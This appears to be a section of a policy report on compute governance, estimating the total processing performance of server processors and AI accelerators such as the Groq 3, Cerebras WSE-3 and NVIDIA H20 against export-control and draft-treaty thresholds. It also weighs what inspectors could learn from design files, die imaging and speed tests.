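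Some new server processors have no matrix engine. Intel launched the Xeon 6980E+ in 2026 with 264 smaller cores, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest puts 18A in the data center* confirms that this family supports only an older set of arithmetic instructions. The 6980E+ fits the same socket as the 6980P, so the package does not show which of the two has matrix engines.

TPP probably overstates AMX's practical performance. OmoriYu calculated that AMX should be 16 times as fast as the processor's ordinary arithmetic units. In a 2023 test, it was 11.7 times as fast on one core but only twice as fast on 112 cores, which OmoriYu attributes to lower clock speeds and imperfect software. Newer software may do better.

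### Processor and graphics cores in one package

AMD's MI300A combines 24 server processor cores with the graphics cores of an accelerator. AMD made it by replacing two of the MI300X's eight compute dies with three processor dies. The Turkish ranking lists it at 1,961 TOPS, three-quarters of the MI300X's 2,615, as expected with six compute dies instead of eight.

TPP: 1,961 × 8 ≈ 15,700

This is within 1% of the H100's TPP. The processor cores have no matrix engines and add less than 1% to the total.

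The MI300A is hard to classify by purpose. Its best-known use is in El Capitan, an American supercomputer built mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so it might not count as a processor "built mainly for AI". It also fits into a socket, as server processors do. It is easy to classify by performance and memory, since its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and it has eight HBM stacks.

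Tesla's D1 is a similar case. CSET lists it as a general-purpose processor, but Tesla designed it to train the AI models for its cars. Tesla's stated speed of 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives a TPP of about 5,800, which is above the threshold regardless of how the chip is classified.

### Share of the die or total size

An inspector could measure how much of a die the matrix engines occupy, but published measurements are few and rather old. In Google's floor plan of its first TPU, which it began using in 2015, the matrix engine takes up 24% of the die and the main memory that feeds it another 29%. In 2018 measurements of Apple's A12 phone chip, the neural engine and its memory took up about 5.8 mm² of 83 mm², or 7%.

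Neither Intel nor NVIDIA appears to publish a comparable figure, but the H100 gives a rough upper limit for the Xeon. The H100 can perform 540,672 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle on 814 mm² of silicon. At the same density, the Xeon 6980P's 131,072 would need about 200 mm², or 9% of its logic area. The true share is probably much lower, because the H100's 814 mm² also includes caches, graphics units and memory interfaces. The share of area used for matrix engines may therefore not distinguish a large server processor from a phone chip.

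Using the matrix engine's share to identify AI accelerators has other weaknesses. A designer can lower the share by adding other circuits to the package, as AMD did for ordinary reasons in the MI300A. A tiny chip for cameras or sensors can also have a high share despite its low performance. Google's Edge TPU, for example, performs only 4 TOPS, a TPP of 32.

Total engine area avoids both problems, but it depends on the manufacturing process. The first TPU's matrix engine occupied up to 80 mm² at 28 nm, and a modern process would fit the same circuits into far less space. An inspector with the design file and some skill could instead count the multiply-accumulates the hardware can perform per cycle, which does not depend on the process.

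| Chip | 8-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop engine, 80 TOPS (assuming 1.5 GHz) | 27,000 | 640 |
| Google TPU v1 (2015) | 66,000 | 730 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 131,000 | 4,200 to 6,700 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 221,000 | 4,992 |
| AMD MI300A | 467,000 | 15,700 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 541,000 | 15,800 |

The A100's TPP falls inside the range for the Xeon, so no TPP threshold reliably separates the two. The number of multipliers does, because the A100 has more of them but runs them at a lower clock speed. A threshold of 200,000 multipliers would separate the first three chips from the last three. It would need regular revision, since a Xeon with 196 cores of the same design would cross it. It would also miss Google's first TPU, a data-centre accelerator with barely more TPP than a good laptop engine today.

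### Where quantity works better than kind

The table applies several legal and proposed definitions to the three chips from the TPP calculations.

| Definition | Laptop chip with an 80 TOPS engine | Xeon 6980P | MI300A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any matrix engine | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Matrix engine and HBM | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Made at 28 nm or better | Covered | Covered | Covered |
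| AI accelerators, excluding ordinary processors | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |
| 3A090 | Not covered | Depends on the clock speed | Covered |
| Chips needed to reach the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s | About 400 | About 60 at 2.0 GHz | About 16 |

A quantitative threshold works best for combined chips, whose classification is a matter of opinion, and for phone and laptop chips, which fall far below any sensible threshold. It works badly for large server processors, which overlap with older accelerators. For server processors, also checking for HBM is more useful than adjusting the threshold, although this would not distinguish the few that have HBM, such as the Xeon Max, from accelerators.

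Limits on clusters have the opposite problem, because the performance of ordinary chips adds up. Sixty Xeon 6980Ps are only 30 ordinary two-processor servers, which many companies own for work unrelated to AI. Read literally, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also require monitoring of an office with 400 new laptops on one network. Leaving out chips with a TPP below 1,600 would exempt the laptops but not the servers, so the treaty would need either a separate rule for server processors or a higher limit for clusters made of them.

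As with gaming cards, a fixed threshold covers more processors over time. An older American rule on exports for military use still applies to 32-bit microprocessors that perform at least 5 billion operations per second, and Intel says many of its processors reach that threshold. A single core of the Xeon in OmoriYu's test could in theory perform 217 billion per second without using AMX.

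## AI accelerators that lack the usual markers

In 2026 NVIDIA began supplying an AI accelerator, the Groq 3, that has no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It keeps its data in memory on the processor die, so it doesn't need an interposer for HBM. An inspector who relied on those two markers would miss it. Cerebras also makes a processor without HBM, using a whole wafer, and Qualcomm and Intel have designed data-centre chips that use the same kind of memory as phones. Each of these designs lacks something that HBM provides, and whether that is tolerable depends on which part of the AI work the chip does.

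### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the ones before it.

A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each occupies about 140 GB. As HackerNoon's *Groq's Deterministic Architecture Is Rewriting the Physics of AI Inference* points out, a chip serving a single user has to read all 140 GB for every token it generates. Two H100s sharing this model can together read 6,700 GB/s from memory and perform 1,978 trillion operations per second. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token.

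| Task | Time to read the weights | Time to do the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Generate one token | 140 ÷ 6,700 ≈ 21 ms | 140 billion ÷ 1,978 trillion ≈ 0.07 ms |
| Read a prompt of 10,000 tokens | 21 ms (one reading serves the whole prompt) | 1,400 trillion ÷ 1,978 trillion ≈ 710 ms |

Memory bandwidth limits decode, so the two H100s can generate at most 48 tokens per second for this user. To generate 1,000 tokens per second, they would need to read memory at 140,000 GB/s. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, and the memory is idle for most of it.

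When a chip serves many users in one batch, each read of the model's weights is shared by all of them. But the chip must also store intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation, called the KV cache, and read them for each new token. Each user has a separate cache, so the amount of data to store and read grows with the number of users.

### Why training still favours HBM

In training, as in prefill, the chip processes many tokens at once and uses each weight many times. *Know Your Enemy, Know Yourself, Part 3*, a blog post by the chip company HyperAccel, describes training as close to compute-bound, meaning that arithmetic is the main limit. This might suggest that cheap, slow memory would be enough.

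Training, however, needs far more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, the correction to it, and several running values at higher precision. The 70-billion-weight model then needs 1,120 GB, eight times as much as for inference, plus space for the intermediate results of each layer. The 1,120 GB alone would fill the memory of 14 H100s or 2,240 Groq 3 chips. Slow memory would also delay some steps between the matrix multiplications, because they do only a few operations on each number they read.

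HBM suits this mixture as a compromise between on-chip memory, which is faster but far too small, and LPDDR, the memory in phones, which is roomy but slower. Other arrangements can work. For example, Cerebras connects its wafers to separate servers whose DRAM holds whatever doesn't fit on the wafer, and XPU.pub (2024) describes customers using this system for training.

### Keeping the model on the chip

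The Groq 3 uses SRAM, the type of memory that processors use for their caches. SRAM normally needs six transistors per bit, compared with one transistor and a capacitor for DRAM, so it takes up much more silicon. But designers can place it right beside the arithmetic units, and the chip can read many small blocks of it at once. According to NVIDIA, each Groq 3 has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150,000 GB/s, about 45 times the H100's.

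Each chip holds only 500 MB, so a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. The example model would need 280 at 16 bits per weight. NVIDIA sells the Groq 3 in racks of 256 chips, which hold 128 GB in total. Each chip has 96 fast links with a combined bandwidth of about 2,500 GB/s in both directions. A compiler schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, so the chips don't lose time waiting for one another.

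NVIDIA pairs these racks with its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and store the KV cache, while the Groq chips handle the parts of decode that use fixed weights. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that the combination generates tokens up to five times as fast for each user, but that total output per watt falls as the Groq chips do more of the work. The product therefore suits customers who will pay for faster token generation.

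The technology came from Groq, a start-up whose earlier chips had 230 MB of SRAM each. 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* (2026) describes a licensing and hiring deal between Nvidia and Groq in December 2025. Samsung makes the chip on a 4 nm process. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reported full production in August 2026.

A rack performs 315,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 1,230 trillion per chip:

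TPP: 1,230 × 8 ≈ 9,800

The Groq 3's total processing performance is twice the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a, so American export law covers the chip even though a test for HBM would miss it. The January 2026 policy on exports to China doesn't count SRAM towards its bandwidth limit, so the Groq 3 probably meets the technical conditions for case-by-case review even though it reads its memory many times faster than the chips for which the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the policy.

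NVIDIA does not appear to have published the die area. SamMobile (2026) reports 98 billion transistors. At the H100's density, these would take up about 1,000 mm², which is above the reticle limit. But SRAM packs transistors more tightly than most logic, so a single die close to the limit is plausible.

Asia Business Daily's *After Joining Hands with Samsung, Will the Game Change?* contrasts the Samsung-made Groq 3 with GPUs that are joined to HBM at TSMC's packaging plants. Inspectors who monitored only those plants and the HBM suppliers would have no record of the Groq 3.

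### A processor the size of a wafer

Cerebras also relies on SRAM, but avoids most of the traffic between chips by keeping the wafer whole. The 84 exposures on its WSE-3 hold 44 GB of SRAM, which takes up half the silicon. A single twelve-die stack of HBM3E holds almost as much, at 36 GB (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*), but the SRAM's bandwidth, 21 million GB/s, is thousands of times higher.

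A wafer always has defects, so Cerebras builds 970,000 small cores on each one and uses 900,000. According to Xie and colleagues, Cerebras orders new masks for the upper wiring layers of every batch, to route signals around the faulty cores. Ordinary chips keep the same masks for long production runs, so these repeated orders could help a mask maker or an inspector identify the product.

The way Cerebras advertises speed makes TPP hard to calculate. Cerebras gives 125,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the WSE-3, but this figure assumes the chip can skip most multiplications because they involve zeros. Xie and colleagues divide it by eight to get the dense speed (the speed without skipping), while XPU.pub says the advertised figure is ten times the dense speed.

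- Dividing by eight: 15,600 × 16 ≈ 250,000 TPP
- Dividing by ten: 12,500 × 16 = 200,000 TPP

Even at the higher figure, one WSE-3 falls just below the 253,000 TPP that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows in an unmonitored cluster. Its performance density at that figure is only 5.4, compared with 19 for the H100, because memory fills so much of the wafer. The chip's total performance alone is enough to require an American export licence. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* notes that Cerebras obtained a licence to sell the previous generation of the chip in the United Arab Emirates.

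In August 2026 Cerebras announced the WSE-3 Turbo, which uses the same wafer design as the WSE-3 at twice the clock speed. Its TPP is 400,000 to 500,000, so a single processor now exceeds the treaty's limit for a cluster. The Cerebras (2026) page *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale* gives the chip's speed as 250 petaflops without mentioning sparsity. Treating that figure as the dense speed would give a TPP of 4 million.

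Futurum's *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip* (2026) reported that racks with three of these processors would ship in the third quarter. OpenAI already runs a fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

Cerebras does its own packaging, so inspectors at TSMC's packaging lines or at an OSAT would never see the processor. Its power and cooling equipment is easy to recognise, however, because a WSE-3 draws about 25 kW at roughly 1 volt, a current of about 25,000 amperes, and its cold plate needs about 100 litres of coolant a minute. Fast links are a poor marker for this chip because its network bandwidth off the wafer is 150 GB/s, or 300 GB/s if that figure counts only one direction. Even the higher figure is half the threshold in the 2022 export rule.

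### Chips with graphics-card memory

A chip that only reads prompts, a step called prefill, needs less memory bandwidth, and NVIDIA designed the Rubin CPX for this purpose. It announced the chip in September 2025 with a single die, 128 GB of GDDR7 and up to 30,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) explains that the chip favours arithmetic over memory bandwidth because prefill depends more on arithmetic. GDDR7 is also cheaper than HBM and sits on the circuit board, so the chip would not have competed for scarce packaging capacity.

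The CPX's announced speed gives a TPP of 120,000, or 60,000 if the speed is a sparse figure, as Lockwood assumes in *Rubin CPX*. NVIDIA does not seem to have published the die area. If the CPX's memory interface is as wide as the one on NVIDIA's largest gaming die, its bandwidth would be about 1,800 GB/s.

An inspector would have found it hard to tell the CPX from a gaming chip by its memory and packaging. Like gaming cards, it combined one die, GDDR7 and video encoders, but it had at least nine times the TPP of an RTX 5090. That difference would have been visible in the matrix engines in the design file.

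Rubin CPX has probably not gone on sale in this form. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported in March that the Groq 3 had replaced the chip in NVIDIA's plans. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*, describes it as delayed, perhaps until the Feynman generation in 2028. A later anonymous summary, 0dev's *Nvidia Reportedly Restarts and Redesigns Rubin CPX GPU for AI Prefill*, says NVIDIA has revived the project with 168 GB of HBM4 for production in early 2027. That report appears to be unconfirmed, but the HBM4 would give the chip the usual marker.

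Sources quoted in PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light of* inferred the project's cancellation from the fact that suppliers had not received the expected orders for circuit boards and GDDR7. This is of interest to an inspectorate because it suggests that people in the trade can tell from large orders for ordinary components whether an accelerator is being made.

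### Chips with phone memory

LPDDR is slower than GDDR, but it is cheap, uses little power and comes in large capacities. It suits models made of many "experts", only a few of which process any given token. For example, a model with 400 billion 8-bit weights that uses 20 billion of them per token needs 400 GB of memory to hold its weights, but the chip reads only 20 GB of them for each token.

Intel's Crescent Island could hold such a model. GamerTech's *Intel Crescent Island* (2026) describes an air-cooled 350 W expansion card with up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, although Intel's own version has 160 GB. TechSpot reports a leaked bandwidth of 684 GB/s, which would be enough for about 34 tokens per second in this example. (The same leak gives a 640-bit interface and a speed of 10.7 Gb/s per pin, which would make 856 GB/s.)

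A photograph of a leaked circuit board shows a large die, according to TweakTown's *Intel Crescent Island PCB leak gives us our first look*, but Intel does not appear to have published the die's area. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026) says Intel gave no speeds either. Crescent Island's speed can be roughly estimated from Intel's B580 gaming card, which has 20 cores of an earlier design and performs 233 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Crescent Island has 32 cores, which would give it a TPP of about 3,000 if each were as fast as the B580's, but the newer cores may be considerably faster. Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026 and start sales in 2027.

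Qualcomm's AI200 has 768 GB of LPDDR5X on each card. The *AI200* page lists a bandwidth of 414,000 GB/s for a rack of 56 cards, or about 7,400 GB/s per card. At normal LPDDR5X speeds, each card would need 5,500 to 7,000 data wires, about as many as the H100 has for its HBM. The rack draws 140 kW, or 2.5 kW per card. The bandwidth and power per card both suggest that each card holds several processors, but Qualcomm doesn't say how many.

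The January 2026 legal limit of 6,500 GB/s covers all DRAM, so an AI200 with a single processor would exceed it, but an AI200 with several might not. Qualcomm publishes neither the AI200's arithmetic speed nor its die area, so outsiders cannot calculate its TPP.

It is also unclear whether customers have received the AI200. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, wrote in July 2026 that the AI200 had not shipped. In November, Qualcomm's page listed it as an active product. According to Qualcomm (2025), the Saudi company Humain aims to deploy 200 MW of Qualcomm racks, starting in 2026. At 140 kW per rack, that would be about 80,000 cards, but there is no public confirmation that any have arrived.

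### Older logic bonded to DRAM

Chinese companies have limited access to both HBM and the newest manufacturing processes. Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has proposed a design that would need neither. It would bond 14 nm processors directly to 18 nm DRAM, and he argues that it could approach the performance of NVIDIA's 4 nm chips (TrendForce, 2025).

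The method, hybrid bonding, presses two very flat surfaces together so that their copper contacts join without solder. The contacts can be less than 10 micrometres apart and cover the whole face of the die, not just its edges. For example, 100,000 connections at only 1 Gb/s each would carry 12,500 GB/s in total, more than eight stacks of HBM3E.

There is therefore good reason to expect high bandwidth, but capacity and heat are problems. One layer of 18 nm DRAM the size of an H100 die would hold roughly 20 GB, so a large model would need several layers or many chips. DRAM also loses its contents faster when it is hot, and in this design it would lie directly against the processor.

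The claims about arithmetic are weaker. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* reports 120 trillion operations per second but doesn't state the number format. If the numbers have 16 bits, the TPP is 1,920, about 12% of the H100's. Such a chip might still match an H100 at generating tokens, which is limited by bandwidth, but not at training.

Geopolitechs adds that Wei envisions a supercomputer that performs 10²¹ operations per second. At the chip's reported speed, that supercomputer would need more than 8 million of them. Nobody appears to have published measurements from a working chip. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* calls the design hypothetical and says there is no evidence that it exists.

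If someone does build this chip, an old process node will no longer be good evidence that a chip isn't a serious accelerator. Counting HBM deliveries would not help either, because the DRAM would arrive as wafers. The best sign would be extremely fine contacts across the whole surface of the logic wafer at the foundry. The draft treaty's 28 nm threshold would cover the chip, along with everything else made at 14 nm.

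### Which markers are left

The table shows what an inspector could look for in the five commercial designs. "Large" again means at least 600 mm² of logic. None of the five has HBM, though a redesigned CPX might.

| Chip | Large logic area | Interposer or bridges | Links of at least 600 GB/s | Other clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 | Probably | None reported | Yes | 500 MB of SRAM on the die |
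| Cerebras WSE-3 | Yes (46,225 mm²) | No | No | Uncut wafer, new masks for each batch |
| Rubin CPX, as announced | Probably | Not needed for its memory | Not known | Far more matrix hardware than a gaming chip |
| Qualcomm AI200 | Not known | Not known | Not known | Very wide LPDDR interface, 768 GB per card |
| Intel Crescent Island | Possibly | None reported | Not known | Up to 20 memory packages around one processor |

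The Groq 3 is easier to identify by its amount of SRAM together with its 2,500 GB/s of links to other processors than by the SRAM alone, because Intel's Xeon 6980P server processor has 504 MB of cache but far slower links. For the LPDDR chips, the width of the memory interface is a better clue than the type of memory. A phone's interface is 64 bits wide, and Crescent Island's is reportedly 640 bits wide.

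### How much AI computing these chips provide

Only the Groq 3 and the Cerebras processors are certain to be in use in quantity, and neither company publishes unit sales. Dataconomy reports that Samsung has raised production for Groq from about 9,000 wafers to 15,000, without making the period clear. If 15,000 is the annual figure and each wafer holds 63 dies, as for the H100, Samsung could make up to 945,000 chips a year. Their combined TPP would be about 9.3 billion. (If the figure is monthly, the total is twelve times higher, but that would fill 44,000 racks a year, which seems far too many.)

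Futurum mentions 600 MW of data-centre capacity for Cerebras. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) puts the power use of a rack of three WSE-3 Turbos at 125 to 135 kW, or about 43 kW per processor. If all 600 MW went to such racks, they would hold about 14,000 processors with a combined TPP of about 7 billion. Much of that capacity is probably not yet in use.

For comparison, Morgan Stanley forecasts 780,000 packaging wafers for NVIDIA in 2026. At about 13 large packages per wafer, that is enough for 10 million accelerators. If each had only the TPP of a B200, their total would be 360 billion. The Groq and Cerebras chips together would add less than 5% to this, and they would be an even smaller share of the whole industry's output. A share of 1% to 4% seems reasonable for 2026, but every step involves a guess and the result could be wrong by a factor of three.

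The share of AI accelerators that lack the usual markers is likely to grow. Xie and colleagues say Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 MW of computing capacity by 2028, which will require it to ship about ten times as many systems as it has shipped so far.

TPP also makes these designs look weaker than memory bandwidth does. 945,000 Groq 3 chips would have over 75% more total memory bandwidth than 10 million B200s, but their combined memory would be less than 500,000 GB, about as much as 1,700 of NVIDIA's B300s have.

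## Why total processing performance cannot be read from a wafer or a package

Chips cut from identical wafers can differ almost sevenfold in total processing performance (TPP), because the maker sets several terms of the TPP formula after the foundry finishes the wafer. The best-documented case is GH100, the die in NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA has also sold this die in the H200, the H800 and, apparently, the H20.

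### When each term is fixed

For a chip built from identical compute units, the legal formula expands to:

TPP = dies × enabled units per die × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second × bit length ÷ 1 trillion

The operation counts already include the legal formula's factor of 2. Each of the H100's compute units performs 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, according to *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The server version has 132 units enabled, and its listed speed implies a clock of about 1.83 GHz:

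1 × 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion × 16 ÷ 1 trillion ≈ 15,800

| Term | When the maker fixes it | Who else could know it by then |
|---|---|---|
| Units built into the die | Design | The foundry, from the design file |
| Operations per unit per cycle | Design sets the maximum, and later settings can lower it | The foundry, with a lot of work |
| Bit lengths | Design sets the possible formats, and later settings can restrict them | The foundry, with a lot of work |
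| Units enabled | After testing | The test engineer |
| Clock speed | Sorting after the test, then firmware | The module maker |
| Dies per package | Packaging | The packaging plant |

A chip's design sets only an upper limit on its processing performance. The GH100 die has 144 compute units, but NVIDIA enables 132 of them in the server module and 114 in the expansion card. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* explains that a die that can't run 132 units reliably can still be sold as a card. Even two cards of the same model may differ inside, because NVIDIA's description of the card allows for either seven or eight active clusters of units.

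A favoured customer may get chips with more units than usual. *LEONARDO* (2023), a description of an Italian supercomputer, lists an A100 with 124 units alongside the standard version, which has 108. At the listed clock speeds, Leonardo's version has a TPP of about 5,700, compared with 4,992 for the standard one.

NVIDIA settled the H100's clock speeds later still. Its 2022 announcement gave preliminary 16-bit speeds of 1,000 trillion operations per second for the module and 800 trillion for the card, but the final figures were 989 and 756 trillion. The card's TPP fell by more than 5% with no change in the number of units, which implies a clock of 1.62 GHz instead of 1.71. The card's board specification gives a higher maximum of 1.755 GHz, but according to the forum thread, a lower limit applies to matrix work. Using the higher clock would give a TPP of 13,100 instead of 12,100.

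A third version, the H100 NVL, has as many active units as the server module but a peak of only 835 trillion operations per second, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). Its matrix clock must therefore be about 1.54 GHz. Even if an inspector could count the active units, the count would be the same for both products, though the H100 NVL has a TPP of 13,400 and the server module has a TPP of 15,800.

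The number of dies is the last term that can raise a chip's TPP by a large factor. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that when a foundry does not control the packaging, a customer can have its dies assembled elsewhere into a product above the thresholds. Suppose a die has a TPP of 1,500, which is below every threshold in 3A090. A package with four of these dies has a TPP of 6,000. The foundry's wafers look the same whichever product the customer plans to make.

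### Four products from one die

The table lists the main products. The clock speeds are the ones that NVIDIA's listed 16-bit speeds imply.

| Product | Units enabled, of 144 | Clock in matrix work (GHz) | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, server module | 132 | 1.83 | 900 | 15,800 |
| H100, expansion card | 114 | 1.62 | 600 | 12,100 |
| H200, server module | 132 | 1.83 | 900 | 15,800 |
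| H800, server module | 132 | 1.83 | 400 | 15,800 |
| H20 | 78 | Not clear | 900 | 2,370 |

The H200 differs from the H100 only in its memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the same die area and 16-bit speed for both, and *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) lists the same clock speeds. The unit count for the H800 module comes from a set of teaching slides, *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. A more careful source, *Benchmarking and Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture* (2024), supports the count indirectly. It lists an H800 expansion card with 114 units, the same number as the H100 card.

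The evidence that the H20 uses the same die as the H100 is circumstantial but strong. When details first leaked, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* could not say whether it was a cut-down H100 or a new design. NVIDIA never published the number of units, and the figure of 78 comes from a benchmark result reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. But according to *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), the H20 has 60 MB of shared cache and six HBM stacks, as a complete GH100 does.

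On 9 November 2023, about three weeks after the American government announced its new thresholds, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that NVIDIA already had samples of the H20 and would begin mass production within a month. Designing a new accelerator takes a year or longer, so this timing also means that NVIDIA must have started from a design it already had, even if it knew roughly what the rule would say.

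If so, identical wafers have supplied products on both sides of the 2023 thresholds, with the H100, H200 and H800 above and the H20 just below. An inspector who judged the packages by their visible hardware would take the H20 to be a better chip than the original H100, because it has more active cache and six working memory stacks instead of five.

### The missing speed of the H20

The H20's unit count does not explain its low TPP. At the H100's maximum clock of 1.98 GHz, 78 fully working units would give:

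78 × 4,096 × 1.98 billion × 16 ÷ 1 trillion ≈ 10,100

That is more than twice the 4,800 threshold and over four times the H20's stated TPP. The teaching slides attribute the H20's speed partly to lower clocks, but the clock would have to be only about 0.46 GHz. At that clock the ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs outside the matrix engines, would reach about 9 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware lists 44 trillion. (With 78 units, 44 trillion would need 2.2 GHz, so one of the reported figures is probably slightly off.)

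The most likely explanation is a separate limit that holds the matrix engines to less than a quarter of the performance their circuits allow, though NVIDIA does not appear to have described one. The H20's 64-bit speed is similarly reduced, to 1 trillion operations per second. The H100 reaches 67 trillion, so the H20's 78 units would reach about 40 trillion at full rate, for a TPP of 2,500. That alone would have put the H20 over the 2,400 threshold, because the rule uses the highest TPP in any format.

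Makers can impose such limits either through permanent settings recorded in the chip after testing, often called fuses, or through firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Fuses are usually much harder to reverse. Neither method changes the pattern that the foundry prints. To judge how lasting a limit is, a regulator needs the maker's account of how it works as well as a speed figure.

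### An upper bound

An inspector can still work out the most that a die could do. For GH100, with every unit enabled and running at 1.98 GHz:

- Operations per cycle: 144 × 4,096 = 589,824
- Operations per second: 589,824 × 1.98 billion ≈ 1,168 trillion
- TPP: 1,168 × 16 ≈ 18,700

The clock speed is the least certain part of this estimate. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming chip, made with the same family of processes, runs at up to 2.52 GHz. A GH100 at that speed would have a TPP of 23,800, though cooling it would be difficult. The original estimate is lower, but still 18% above the H100's actual TPP and nearly eight times the H20's. There is no useful lower bound on TPP, because the maker can disable as much of the chip as it likes.

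This calculation assumes that the inspector knows the design. An inspector who knows only the die's area and process has to use the TPP per square millimetre of a known chip. GH100's bound is about 23 TPP per square millimetre (18,700 ÷ 814), and NVIDIA's B200, made on a closely related process, reaches about 22. The table applies 23 to dies of several sizes.

| Die area (mm²) | Highest plausible TPP at 23 per mm² | What the inspector can conclude |
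|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,150 | Below every threshold by itself |
| 70 | 1,600 | At the lowest threshold |
| 100 (typical phone processor) | 2,300 | Could be covered |
| 209 | 4,800 | Could reach the main threshold |
| 814 | 18,700 | Could be an H100, an H20 or a network switch |

An inspector who knows only a die's area and process can therefore clear only very small dies. A typical phone processor would not pass, although it is clearly not an accelerator. Raising the cut-off until phone chips passed would be a mistake, as AMD's MI355X shows. Each of its eight compute dies measures about 110 mm² and contributes about 7,550 to the chip's TPP, or roughly 69 per square millimetre. The dies use a newer process, and AMD has moved much of the other circuitry onto separate silicon. An inspector using the GH100 figure would have estimated at most about 2,500 for each die.

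The reference figure therefore has to come from the densest matrix hardware yet made on the same process, with some margin for a better design. A larger margin makes the bound safer but clears fewer chips. With a reference figure of 69 per square millimetre, only dies smaller than about 23 mm² would be certain to stay below 1,600.

### Inspecting the design file

The design file contains every unit and wire, so it could replace the borrowed figure with a real count. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees two obstacles to this, restrictive contracts and the difficulty of judging performance from a file. Both remain even when the foundry keeps control of the wafer through packaging and testing.

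A government could remove the contractual obstacle by making inspection a condition of manufacture, but the technical obstacle is harder to remove. The file that the foundry receives consists of billions of shapes, and nothing in it identifies which of them form a circuit that multiplies numbers. An engineer would have to find the repeated blocks, reconstruct the circuit in one of them, and work out how many operations it performs per cycle and in which number formats. Estimating the clock speed would then require simulating how quickly signals cross the slowest paths.

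Checking a declaration would be easier than analyzing a chip without one. If a customer declared 144 units with four matrix engines each, an engineer could look for 144 matching blocks and study one of them closely. Misplaced or extra blocks would need an explanation. This check would not catch a customer who declared the right number of units but understated what each one did, unless the engineer completed the harder analysis.

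Even a perfect reading of GH100's file would give an upper bound of about 18,700, the total processing performance of the most powerful product NVIDIA could make from the die. The file would not show that NVIDIA planned to sell some of the dies as H20s.

### Imaging a finished die

An inspectorate without the file can photograph the die instead. An infrared image from the back shows the large blocks within minutes, but identifying the circuits requires an electron microscope and stripping off the wiring layer by layer, which destroys the die.

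Imaging time depends heavily on how much of the die is worth examining. At 10 nm per pixel, which is barely fine enough for the smallest wires, one layer of GH100's 814 mm² die contains about 8 trillion pixels. A microscope that records 10 million pixels per second would need more than nine days per layer, and a modern chip has well over a dozen layers. But GH100 repeats the same unit 144 times, and one unit takes up at most 5.7 mm², which the same microscope could cover in about an hour and a half per layer. Preparing the sample and interpreting the images would probably take much longer than recording them, so the main cost is likely to be skilled labour and access to the equipment.

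Public demonstrations have mostly used older and smaller chips. Researchers in Bochum compared microscope images of four chips, from 90 nm to 28 nm, with design files in which colleagues had secretly made 40 small changes. They found 37, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. Counting multipliers is easier, because a multiplier is far larger than these changes, but the misses suggest that errors become more common as features shrink.

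Imaging would be good evidence that a wafer carries the design a company declared. But it cannot reveal a product's total processing performance (TPP), because units the maker has switched off have the same shapes as working ones, and clock speed leaves no pattern.

### Measuring the speed

Running the chip avoids most of these problems, but requires a packaged chip with power and cooling. While the chip is still on the wafer, it is rarely practical to supply hundreds of watts through fine probes and remove the heat. The maker may also not yet have chosen the final settings.

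Because the H20 has faster memory, a laboratory that compared it with an H100 by generating text for a few users could conclude that the H20 was the stronger chip. According to *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), the full difference in arithmetic speed appears only in tasks that need more than about 590 eight-bit operations for each byte fetched from memory.

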